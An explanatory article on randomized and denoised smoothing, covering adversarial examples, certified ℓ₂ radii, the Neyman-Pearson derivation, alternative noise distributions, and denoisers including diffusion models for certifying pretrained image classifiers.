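# Randomized and denoised smoothing: certifying large pretrained classifiers without redesigning them

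## What a robustness certificate says and why most need a special network

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A theorem converts the winning margin into a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the result. Denoised smoothing puts a noise-removing model in front of the classifier, so that an ordinary pretrained classifier can handle the noise without retraining. Both methods belong to the study of certified robustness, which developed because small changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it.

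### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces two standard illustrations: a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after the addition of invisible noise, and a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which any driver would still recognise. Let f be the classifier, x the input and δ the perturbation, meaning the change the attacker adds. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if δ is small and f(x + δ) differs from f(x). An attacker who has the network's parameters can find such a δ systematically, by computing how the network's error responds to each pixel, nudging every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeating.

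Calling a change to an input "small" requires a way to measure its size. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis et al., 2018) defines the usual measures, of which three matter most. The ℓ₀ size is the number of input values that changed, regardless of how much, so a sticker on a road sign has a small ℓ₀ size. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value, so a faint tint over the whole picture has a small ℓ∞ size. The ℓ₂ size is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness to changes measured by ℓ₂ size.

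With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that a perturbation of ℓ₂ size 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and shifting every one of them by a single step already gives an ℓ₂ size of about 1.5. An ℓ₂ certificate therefore guarantees robustness only within a much smaller ℓ∞ radius. Undefended networks do badly on either measure. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, note that modern classifiers often fall to almost 0% accuracy when an attacker can make perturbations of ℓ₂ size up to just 0.5.

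### Defences that held until someone tried harder

The first response was to build classifiers that resisted the known attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most of these empirical defences into three approaches: training on adversarial examples, detecting and rejecting suspicious inputs, and "purifying" inputs to remove the perturbation. The evidence for an empirical defence is that the attacks its designers tried did not work, but Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

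The best-known attack on non-certified defences is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which tested nine from ICLR 2018 and broke six completely and a seventh partly. All seven still had adversarial examples, but they spoiled the gradient that attackers use to decide which way to change each pixel. This was often simple to get round. Where a defence cleaned the image with a non-differentiable step before classifying it, the attackers ran that step as usual but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. The approximation was close enough because a good cleaning step changes the image very little.

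The exercise left intact the original claims for adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. But Cohen and colleagues point out that even with adversarial training, one can usually say only that a specific attack failed to change a given prediction. A defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs to find only one that does. Attacks are also getting easier to carry out. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether language-model agents can break defences unaided, and with the models of early 2025, the best agent succeeded on 21% of the real research implementations.

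### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof, for one input x and one radius r, that the classifier f returns the same class everywhere within distance r of x. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) write it as a function that returns yes only if f(x̃) = f(x) for every x̃ within r of x. The proof does not depend on how an attacker finds x̃, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof succeeds.

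In deployment, an attacker may have altered the input before the classifier receives it. A certificate computed on the altered input is still useful because ℓ₂ distance is symmetric. If the certified radius is 0.5 and the attacker moved the input by less than that, the clean original lies inside the certified region and would have received the same class.

A "no" is less informative than a "yes" because most certification procedures are sound but incomplete. Sound means that a "yes" is always right. Incomplete means that a "no" may occur either because an adversarial example exists or because the proof method was too crude to rule one out.

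A toy network illustrates the difference. It has one input, x, and two hidden units, a and b, which both return x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The network returns class A whenever its score, a − b + 0.1, is above zero. Since a and b are always equal, the score is always 0.1, and no change to the input can change the answer. Interval arithmetic can't prove this at x = 0.5 for changes of up to 0.2. It gives each unit a range of 0.3 to 0.7, and the lowest score those ranges allow is 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.3, which is below zero. The proof fails because the calculation treats a and b as independent, when they are always equal. With changes of up to 0.04, the ranges shrink to 0.46–0.54, the lowest score is 0.02, and the proof succeeds. At this input, the method certifies only radii below 0.05, although the network is robust at any radius.

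Researchers grade a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten test images correctly, and five of those eight have a certified radius of 0.5 or more. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%, whatever radii the two wrong predictions have. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as r grows. No attack within radius r can push accuracy on those test images below the certified accuracy. Running an actual attack gives an upper bound, and the accuracy under the best possible attack lies between the two.

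### Why verification depends on the layers

The interval calculation was possible because we knew exactly how the toy network was built. Most certificates for neural networks work like this, by tracing what each layer does to a small region of inputs. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the main obstacle as a trade-off between scalability and tightness: so far, a method can handle large networks or prove radii close to the true ones, but not both.

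Exact solvers give the tightest certificates. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once those states are fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. An exact solver works through the on-off patterns that the perturbed inputs could produce. In the worst case every undecided unit doubles the number of patterns, and the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on all networks. Good pruning helps a great deal in practice, but Li and colleagues still put the practical limit at roughly 10,000 neurons and six layers for a network with ordinary training, and at about 100,000 neurons for one trained specifically to be easy to verify. Researchers have also found some of these solvers to be unsound once floating-point rounding is taken into account.

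Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Its simplest form repeats the interval arithmetic of the toy example layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network. The slack from each layer carries into the next, and in an ImageNet-sized network, plain intervals end up too wide to exclude anything. (ImageNet is the standard large image classification test, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.) Tighter versions track linear relations between units, but they too fail to certify anything useful on ordinary networks much deeper than ten layers. The survey also describes a full linear-programming version, which can take hours or days for a single small image from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, and still usually returns radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact ones.

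A third family of methods relies on a Lipschitz bound, a cap on how fast the network's scores can change as the input moves. This limits how fast the winning score's lead can shrink, so dividing the lead by that limit gives a safe distance. For a stack of layers, these methods commonly compute the bound by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. Twenty layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 2²⁰, about a million, even if the network never stretches distances between real inputs by nearly that much. The certified radius shrinks in proportion as the bound grows.

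The usual solution is to change the network. Developers add the verifier's bound to the training objective, or build layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. This works, and such deterministic certificates have since scaled to ImageNet. But the resulting network is made for one verifier, and Li and colleagues report that models trained for one method often certify poorly under another. Zargarbashi and colleagues add that these methods need full access to the model and often have to be adapted for each new kind of layer. They are therefore of little use to the owner of a large classifier that is already trained, and even less to a customer who can reach it only through an API.

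### Certifying the vote instead

Randomized smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box, so the classifier can have any architecture. The method uses only the class labels that the base classifier assigns to noisy copies of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often under the noise.

The smoothed classifier's robustness can be proved even when the base network's cannot. If δ is short compared with the spread of the noise, the clouds of noisy copies around x and x + δ overlap almost entirely. However erratic the base classifier is, its vote shares cannot differ much between the two clouds, so a class that wins by a wide margin at x must still win at x + δ. The argument needs only the vote shares and the shape of the noise, and the certified radius grows with the noise level and with the winner's share of the vote. However, certification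 can require running the base classifier many times. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, and because those copies are only a sample, there remains a small chance that a stated certificate is wrong.

Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind in 2018 with PixelDP. They derived it from differential privacy, a theory of adding noise to database queries so that no single record noticeably affects the answer. If the pixels are treated as records, the same inequalities limit how far a small change to the pixels can move a prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a larger radius using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest bound possible for Gaussian noise when only the base classifier's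 vote shares are known. In a comparison published by Carlini and colleagues in 2022, certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 rose from 16% for PixelDP to 49% for the 2019 method, which required a base classifier trained on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, removed that requirement by training a denoiser to clean the images before a fixed classifier sees them, but reached only 33%. Carlini and colleagues instead used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise, and reached 71%, higher than any specially trained network at that radius. Part of the gain probably came from their classifier, which was trained on extra data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean ones a classifier learned from.

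These certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier. Salman and colleagues are explicit that their method does not make the original pretrained classifier robust. Run on its own, that classifier is as easy to fool as before, even on images that carry certificates. A single pass through the denoiser and classifier, without the vote, has no guarantee either, so a team that certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys one call per input to save money is running a system without a certificate. The pretrained and smoothed classifiers also differ in ordinary accuracy. The pretrained classifier that Carlini and colleagues started from scores 88.6% on clean ImageNet images, while the smoothed classifier they built around it scores 82.8% in the configuration behind the 71% figure.

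A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct, only that it is constant. A classifier that returned "panda" for every picture would be perfectly robust. Real classifiers can also have wrong predictions certified. In an ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70% of the images at radius 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong. Certified accuracy excludes these mistakes, while the share of inputs with a certificate counts them as successes.

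## Deriving the certified radius from the vote under noise

For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how the certified radius depends on the noise level and the vote shares.

Let f be the base classifier, x the input and ε the noise, which adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to each input value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy:

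g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

Let A be that class, p_A its probability, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g also returns A at x + δ for every perturbation δ whose ℓ₂ size is below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, but the formula remains valid with a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B in their place. A finite sample of noisy copies is enough to estimate these bounds.

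The class probabilities sum to 1, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Substituting 1 − p_A for p_B reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the version that most implementations use. This version gives a smaller radius than necessary when the losing votes are spread over several classes. Suppose σ is 0.5, A gets 60% of the vote and no other class gets more than 10%. The full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the short one gives 0.13. If A leads with only 40%, the short formula certifies nothing, while the full one still gives 0.15 against a runner-up with 20%. Cohen and colleagues accepted the smaller radius because, in their experiments, the votes that A did not get usually went to a single class.

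### What Φ⁻¹ does to a vote share

Φ(z) is the probability that a random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. It converts a vote share into a number of standard deviations, and multiplying by σ turns that number into a distance in input space.

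With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.253, or about 0.13. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds about as much radius as raising it from 0.6 to 0.9.

The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. But p_A can equal 1 only if the base classifier returns A almost everywhere, because Gaussian noise can land anywhere in input space, even if the probability is tiny.

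### The base classifier that loses the most votes

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose f returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, where p_A is above one half. Adding a perturbation δ to the input moves the centre of this cloud of copies from x to x + δ without changing its shape. To certify the prediction, we must show that f still returns A on more than half of the moved cloud. The proof must hold for any function f that returns A on a share p_A of the original cloud, because we know nothing else about f.

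Cohen and colleagues therefore consider all the base classifiers that return A on a share p_A of the original cloud, and find the one that returns A least often on the moved cloud. If this worst-case classifier still returns A on more than half of the moved cloud, the actual base classifier must too.

A two-class classifier is defined by the region of input space that it labels A. The worst region must contain a share p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved one. It consists of all the points where the density of the moved cloud divided by the density of the original cloud is below a cut-off, which is set so that the region's share of the original cloud is p_A. Any other region with the same share of the original cloud includes some points with high ratios and leaves out some with low ones. Swapping these, while keeping the share of the original cloud fixed, would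 lower the region's share of the moved cloud. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

For two Gaussian clouds, the price of z works out as

exp( (2 δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² )

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ₂ size of δ. The only part that varies with z is δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The cut-off is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The worst base classifier is a half-space: it returns A for everything on the near side of the boundary and B for everything beyond it.

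It remains to find where the boundary lies. Along the direction of δ, the original cloud is an ordinary bell curve centred on x with standard deviation σ. For a share p_A of it to fall on the near side, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves A with a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This share falls to one half exactly when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, which happens at the certified radius, ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

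With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 again, the boundary is 0.64 away. A keeps at least 75% of the vote after a perturbation of size 0.3 and at least 61% after one of size 0.5. At 0.64 the lower bound falls to 50%, so A is no longer guaranteed to win.

The proof also explains how noise can protect against a perturbation much smaller than the noise itself. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a total ℓ₂ length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64. Nearly all of that length is perpendicular to δ, where it makes no difference to the worst case. Along δ, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the radius depends on this value.

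With more than two classes, the argument needs a second half-space for A's rival, B. In the worst case for A, this half-space lies on the far side of x, holds a share p_B of the original cloud, and gains as much as possible from the move. B's share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ) while A's falls. The two shares approach each other at the same rate on the Φ⁻¹ scale, so each covers half the gap before they meet, which is why the full formula has a factor of one half.

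### The same radius from a limit on slope

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived the same formula from a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a classifier's output can change, which other certification methods compute layer by layer. Let s(x) be the probability that f returns a given class on noisy copies of x. They proved that Φ⁻¹(s(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so moving the input by a distance r changes it by at most r/σ. The top class's value starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) and can fall by at most r/σ, while the runner-up's starts at Φ⁻¹(p_B) and can rise by at most r/σ, so the two cannot meet before r reaches R.

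The proof uses the half-space again. With σ = 1, the slope of s in a direction u is the average of u·ε over all noisy copies, counting a copy as zero unless f gives it the class in question. For a fixed vote share p, this average is largest when f gives the class to exactly those copies with the largest values of u·ε, which form a half-space. The average then equals the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is one divided by that height, so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(s) is at most 1.

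Applying Φ⁻¹ first gives a much larger radius when the vote share is close to 1. A single bound on the slope of the raw vote share has to cover the steepest case, a share near one half, even though a share close to 1 can only change slowly. Salman and colleagues also derive such a bound, √(2/π)/σ, which limits the radius to 0.63σ even if the vote is unanimous. The half-space calculation halves that bound, but the radius still cannot exceed 1.25σ. With σ = 0.5, the halved bound gives nearly the same radius as the exact formula at p_A = 0.6, but at p_A = 0.99 it gives 0.61 instead of 1.16.

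This Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise, and with σ = 0.5 it is 2. The argument also works for any score between 0 and 1, so a smoothed classifier can average the base classifier's confidence scores instead of counting its top choices. Anderson and colleagues state the theorem in that form.

### Why the same vote cannot certify more

R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-space construction gives a base classifier that has exactly these vote shares at x but whose smoothed version does not return A at x + δ. The real base classifier might be that one, so no valid proof from the vote shares alone can cover δ. This holds in every direction, so the set of perturbations that Gaussian smoothing can certify from the vote is exactly an ℓ₂ ball.

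A linear classifier attains the bound. Its decision boundary is flat, and its true robust radius is the distance from x to that boundary. Smoothing doesn't change its predictions, because more than half of a Gaussian's mass always lies on the same side of the boundary as its centre. If the boundary is 0.64 away, p_A is 0.90 with σ = 0.5 and 0.74 with σ = 1, and the formula gives a radius of 0.64 in both cases.

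For neural networks, which are not linear, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme example with a one-dimensional input. Suppose σ is 1 and the base classifier returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A wins 54% of the vote, which certifies a radius of 0.1. But the true radius is infinite, because moving the input in either direction puts fewer noisy copies in B's interval, so A still wins. The certificate is only 0.1 because a half-space classifier with its boundary 0.1 from x would give the same vote at x.

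Closing that gap requires more information about the base classifier. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that obtains larger radii by computing many more statistics of the base classifier, but the algorithm is about 100 times slower than methods that use only the top-class probability.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, which can contain steps that have no gradient and can even be random, giving different answers to the same input. The proof still holds if the network is replaced with a newer one or another model is put in front of it, although the vote has to be measured again. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that p_A is large, so a network that cannot recognise noisy images will get a small radius or none.

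### What the earlier bounds gave away

Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. obtained smaller radii than Cohen et al. because they used general-purpose inequalities instead of solving for the worst case directly.

PixelDP, the method of Lecuyer and colleagues, takes its inequality from differential privacy. Two numbers, β and γ, limit how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the original and the moved cloud:

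P(outcome on one cloud) ≤ e^β × P(same outcome on the other) + γ

Applying this inequality once to A and once to B shows that A stays ahead if p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ. A standard result about Gaussian noise then gives values of β and γ for a given σ and ‖δ‖. Both steps reduce the certified radius. The original inequality must hold for every possible outcome, so it is usually looser than necessary for the actual vote shares. The Gaussian result is valid only for β up to 1, so even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of no more than 0.57σ.

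Li and colleagues instead measure how far apart the two clouds are with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order k. For two Gaussian clouds it equals k‖δ‖²/2σ². Running both clouds through the base classifier cannot increase it, so the two sets of vote shares differ by at most that much. They then prove that the winning class can change only if the divergence between the vote shares is at least

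−log( 1 − p_A − p_B + 2M ), where M = ( ½ (p_A^(1−k) + p_B^(1−k)) )^(1/(1−k))

The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ that stays below this threshold for some choice of k. Unlike the earlier method, this one does not cap the radius. But it still reduces the relation between two distributions to one number, and shifting a Gaussian generally cannot produce the vote shares that would change the winner at the lowest divergence.

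Evaluating the three formulas at σ = 0.5, with p_B set to 1 − p_A, gives these radii:

| Top-class probability | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

Each row describes one smoothed classifier with one true radius. The improvement from left to right comes entirely from better mathematics and requires no extra model calls.

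### Other noise for other kinds of change

The flour-buying argument holds for any noise distribution, not just Gaussian noise. The worst base classifier still takes the points with the lowest ratio of densities first, but the shape of the resulting region depends on the noise, and so does the kind of perturbation for which the certificate is strongest.

Uniform noise and the ℓ₁ size make a simple example. The ℓ₁ size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values. Suppose the noise adds to each input value a random number drawn evenly from the range −λ to λ. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, all parts of it equally likely. A perturbation slides the cube. Where the old and new cubes overlap, the density is the same as before, so the most that A can lose is the part of the old cube that the new one no longer covers. Changing one input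 value by δᵢ uncovers a share |δᵢ|/2λ of the cube, and changing several uncovers at most the sum of their shares. The total loss is therefore at most the ℓ₁ size of the perturbation divided by 2λ. A keeps its majority as long as that is less than p_A − ½, which gives

R = 2λ (p_A − ½)

as the certified ℓ₁ radius, the same formula that Yang and colleagues list. Unlike the Gaussian radius, it cannot grow beyond λ, because a perturbation that moves one value by 2λ leaves no overlap at all and so even a unanimous vote says nothing about the new cube.

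A Gaussian certificate also covers ℓ₁ changes, since the ℓ₁ size of a perturbation is never smaller than its ℓ₂ size. For a fair comparison, uniform and Gaussian noise can both be given a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes λ about 0.87. At p_A = 0.9, uniform noise certifies an ℓ₁ radius of 0.69 and Gaussian noise 0.64. At p_A = 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies the larger radius, 1.16 compared with 0.85. This fits a theorem by Yang and colleagues that when the top class only just wins, the best shape for the noise is a cube against ℓ₁ changes and a sphere, the shape of a Gaussian cloud, against ℓ₂ changes.

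The theorem covers only close votes, so they also trained ImageNet classifiers at a range of noise levels and took the best result at each ℓ₁ radius. At radius 1, certified accuracy was 49% with uniform noise and 40% with Laplace noise, which is more sharply peaked and had given the best earlier results. At radius 4, it was 25% with uniform noise and 14% with Laplace. The cube's advantage in close votes probably mattered so much because large radii require heavy noise, which leaves few votes one-sided. For ℓ₂ changes, they tried several other spherically symmetric distributions, and none beat the Gaussian.

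The choice of noise helps much less against ℓ∞ changes, where the radius that any noise can certify from the vote alone shrinks as the number of input values grows. For other threats, the noise may not involve adding numbers to the input. Anderson and colleagues list discrete noise for attacks that alter a limited number of input values, and noise stronger in some directions than in others, which certifies a stretched region instead of a ball. Certificates for text also depend on discrete noise, such as hiding a random subset of the words.

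## Adding a denoiser so that a fixed classifier tolerates noise

An ordinary classifier recognises too few noisy copies of its input for smoothing to give a useful certificate. When Salman and colleagues smoothed a standard, unmodified ResNet-50, an image classifier that normally gets about 76% of ImageNet right, its certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 was 4%.

The noise alone causes most of the failures. With σ = 0.25, each colour value of each pixel typically changes by a quarter of the full brightness range, and the network was trained only on clean photographs. In the configuration behind the 4% figure, the smoothed classifier labelled 12% of the images correctly even without an attacker. Certification also requires a very one-sided vote. For a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, the network must label at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly.

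The owner of the classifier can raise that share by retraining the classifier on noisy images, training a denoiser to clean the images before classification, or using an existing diffusion model as the denoiser.

### Retraining the classifier on noisy images

Cohen and colleagues retrained the network. At every training step they added fresh Gaussian noise to the images and kept the labels, so the network learned to classify pictures at the noise level it would later face in the vote. For a ResNet-50, this raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 52% in the measurements of Salman and colleagues. (The 49% in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues is the figure from the original paper.)

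Later training methods optimise the vote more directly. SmoothAdv, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, finds adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier and trains the base classifier on them. MACER adds the certified radius to the training objective. A method called Consistency penalises the network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image. In the figures that Carlini and colleagues collected, SmoothAdv reaches 56% at radius 0.5 and MACER 57%. Consistency reaches only 50% at that radius, but at radius 1.0 it reaches 44%, compared with 37% for plain noise training.

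All of these methods need the weights, the training data and enough computing power to retrain the network. Jeong and Shin (2023) note in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that some of the later ones take eight times as much computation as plain noise training. Researchers also usually train a separate network for each noise level. Because noise training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, a company that wants both full accuracy and certificates has to maintain two models.

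### Training a denoiser for a fixed classifier

Salman and colleagues left the classifier alone and trained a second network, D, to remove the noise. The base classifier is then the two networks in sequence:

f(x + ε) = classifier(D(x + ε))

The proof stays the same, and a good denoiser raises p_A.

Earlier "purifying" defences tried to remove the adversarial perturbation, which the attacker chooses. The denoiser in denoised smoothing only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, and the defender knows that noise's distribution exactly. If the denoiser works badly, the vote becomes closer and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid. Lecuyer and colleagues had already placed a denoising network in front of a classifier in 2018, but then trained the classifier further.

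Salman and colleagues compared two training objectives for the denoiser. The usual one in image processing is the reconstruction loss, the average of

‖D(x + ε) − x‖²

over training images and noise. It needs no labels, but it counts every pixel error equally, whether or not the error affects the classification. The stability loss instead compares the classifier's output on the denoised image with the class it gives the clean original, and penalises the denoiser when they differ. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the denoiser, and only the denoiser's weights change. This needs no human labels either, because the classifier's own predictions take their place. Using the true labels instead made little difference.

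On CIFAR-10, training on the stability loss from the start produced the best denoisers. This took too much compute on ImageNet, so Salman and colleagues trained on the reconstruction loss for about nine hours on four GPUs and then on the stability loss for another 42 hours. The resulting images look worse to a person. For example, a denoised elephant has strange artefacts that the reconstruction denoiser does not produce. But the certified accuracy is higher, since the denoiser only has to preserve the features that the classifier uses.

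The stability loss requires white-box access, meaning access to the classifier's weights, because the gradient has to pass through them. A customer of a commercial service has only black-box access, which means they can only submit images and receive labels. For this case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser against surrogates, which are other classifiers for the same task whose weights are available. To protect a ResNet-50, they used a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34 as the surrogate, and the two gave similar results. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 33% with white-box access and 31% with black-box access.

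Using surrogates reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 56% with white-box access to the classifier and 45% with black-box access. It was 7% without a denoiser and 59% for a network trained with noise. A denoiser trained only on the stability loss needed 14 surrogates to work well on an unseen classifier, but a denoiser first trained on the reconstruction loss needed only one surrogate.

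These denoisers were much weaker at larger radii. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the white-box version certified 14% of the images, compared with 39% for noise training.

Salman and colleagues also tried the method on four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without any knowledge of the underlying models. They took the label with the highest confidence as each service's answer and ran the certification on 100 ImageNet images, using 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25. On all four services, certified accuracy was higher with a denoiser than without one. The trial was small because each noisy copy requires a call to the service, so testing one denoiser on one service took 10,000 calls. It also could not have certified large radii, since even a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of only about 0.38 at this noise level with a failure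 probability of 0.001. Certified accuracy on Azure rose when they increased the number of copies to 1,000.

### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

By 2022 there was no need to train a denoiser for ordinary photographs, because image generators already contained good ones. A diffusion model learns from images to which its developers have added a known amount of noise. A timestep t sets the amount, and the noisy training image is

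x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The number α_t starts near 1, where the image is almost clean, and falls towards 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. The model receives x_t and t and learns to estimate the noise, which is equivalent to estimating the clean image.

Randomized smoothing produces x + σε instead, with the image at full strength. Multiplying this by √α_t gives √α_t · x + √α_t · σε, which has the same form as x_t. The amounts of noise also agree if √α_t · σ = √(1 − α_t), or

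σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

Carlini and colleagues built their whole method on this equation:

1. Find the timestep t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ².
2. Add Gaussian noise to the input and multiply the result by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once at timestep t and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate with an ordinary classifier.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for every noisy copy gives the vote. The code takes fewer than 15 lines, but it must convert the noise level to the diffusion model's pixel scale. These models expect values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so the noise level doubles too. For σ = 0.5, the converted noise level is 1.0, and the equation gives α_t = 0.5. For σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, α_t is 0.8 and 0.2, respectively.

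Kyungmin Lee had combined smoothing with a diffusion model in 2021 and reached 41% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues had better models. Their denoiser was Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol's diffusion model, which has 552 million parameters and generates ImageNet-like pictures without being given a class. Their classifier was BEiT-large, which has 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on clean images. They changed neither model, and tested 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

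| Noise level σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, since even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of at most about 3.2σ. The left-hand column shows that certifying larger radii lowers accuracy even without an attack. At σ = 1.0, BEiT-large fails on more than a quarter of the images it normally gets right.

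The method's lead over noise-trained networks was also limited to small radii. At radius 0.5, it was 14 percentage points ahead of the best of them. At 2.0 it was about level, and at 3.0 its 13.1% was well below the 23.4% of the best noise-trained ensemble.

### How much of the gain came from the classifier

The jump from 49% for the 2019 method to 71% can't be credited to the diffusion denoiser alone, because the classifier changed too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the two changes separately in *DiffSmooth*. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the diffusion denoiser in front of it got 49.0% at radius 0.5, and a noise-trained ResNet-50 with no denoiser got 48.6%. They also trained BEiT-large on noisy images and used it without a denoiser, which gave 70.2%, almost the same as the 71.1% of Carlini and colleagues.

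With the same classifier, the diffusion model does about as well as noise training at this radius, so nearly all of the 22-point gain over the 2019 method came from replacing ResNet-50 with BEiT-large. The comparison is imperfect because the two BEiT experiments used different image resolutions and test samples, but their results differ by only one point, which makes another explanation unlikely.

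The improvement over the earlier denoisers comes from the diffusion model. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, the custom denoiser of Salman and colleagues reached 33% and the diffusion model reached 49%, although neither the diffusion model nor the classifier was trained for this purpose.

### One denoising step or many

A diffusion model normally generates an image over hundreds of steps. At each step it estimates the clean image, then mixes that estimate with the current image and some fresh noise to get a slightly less noisy image for the next step. Carlini and colleagues stopped after the first estimate, which takes far less computation. Their classifiers were also more accurate on these estimates than on the output of the full process.

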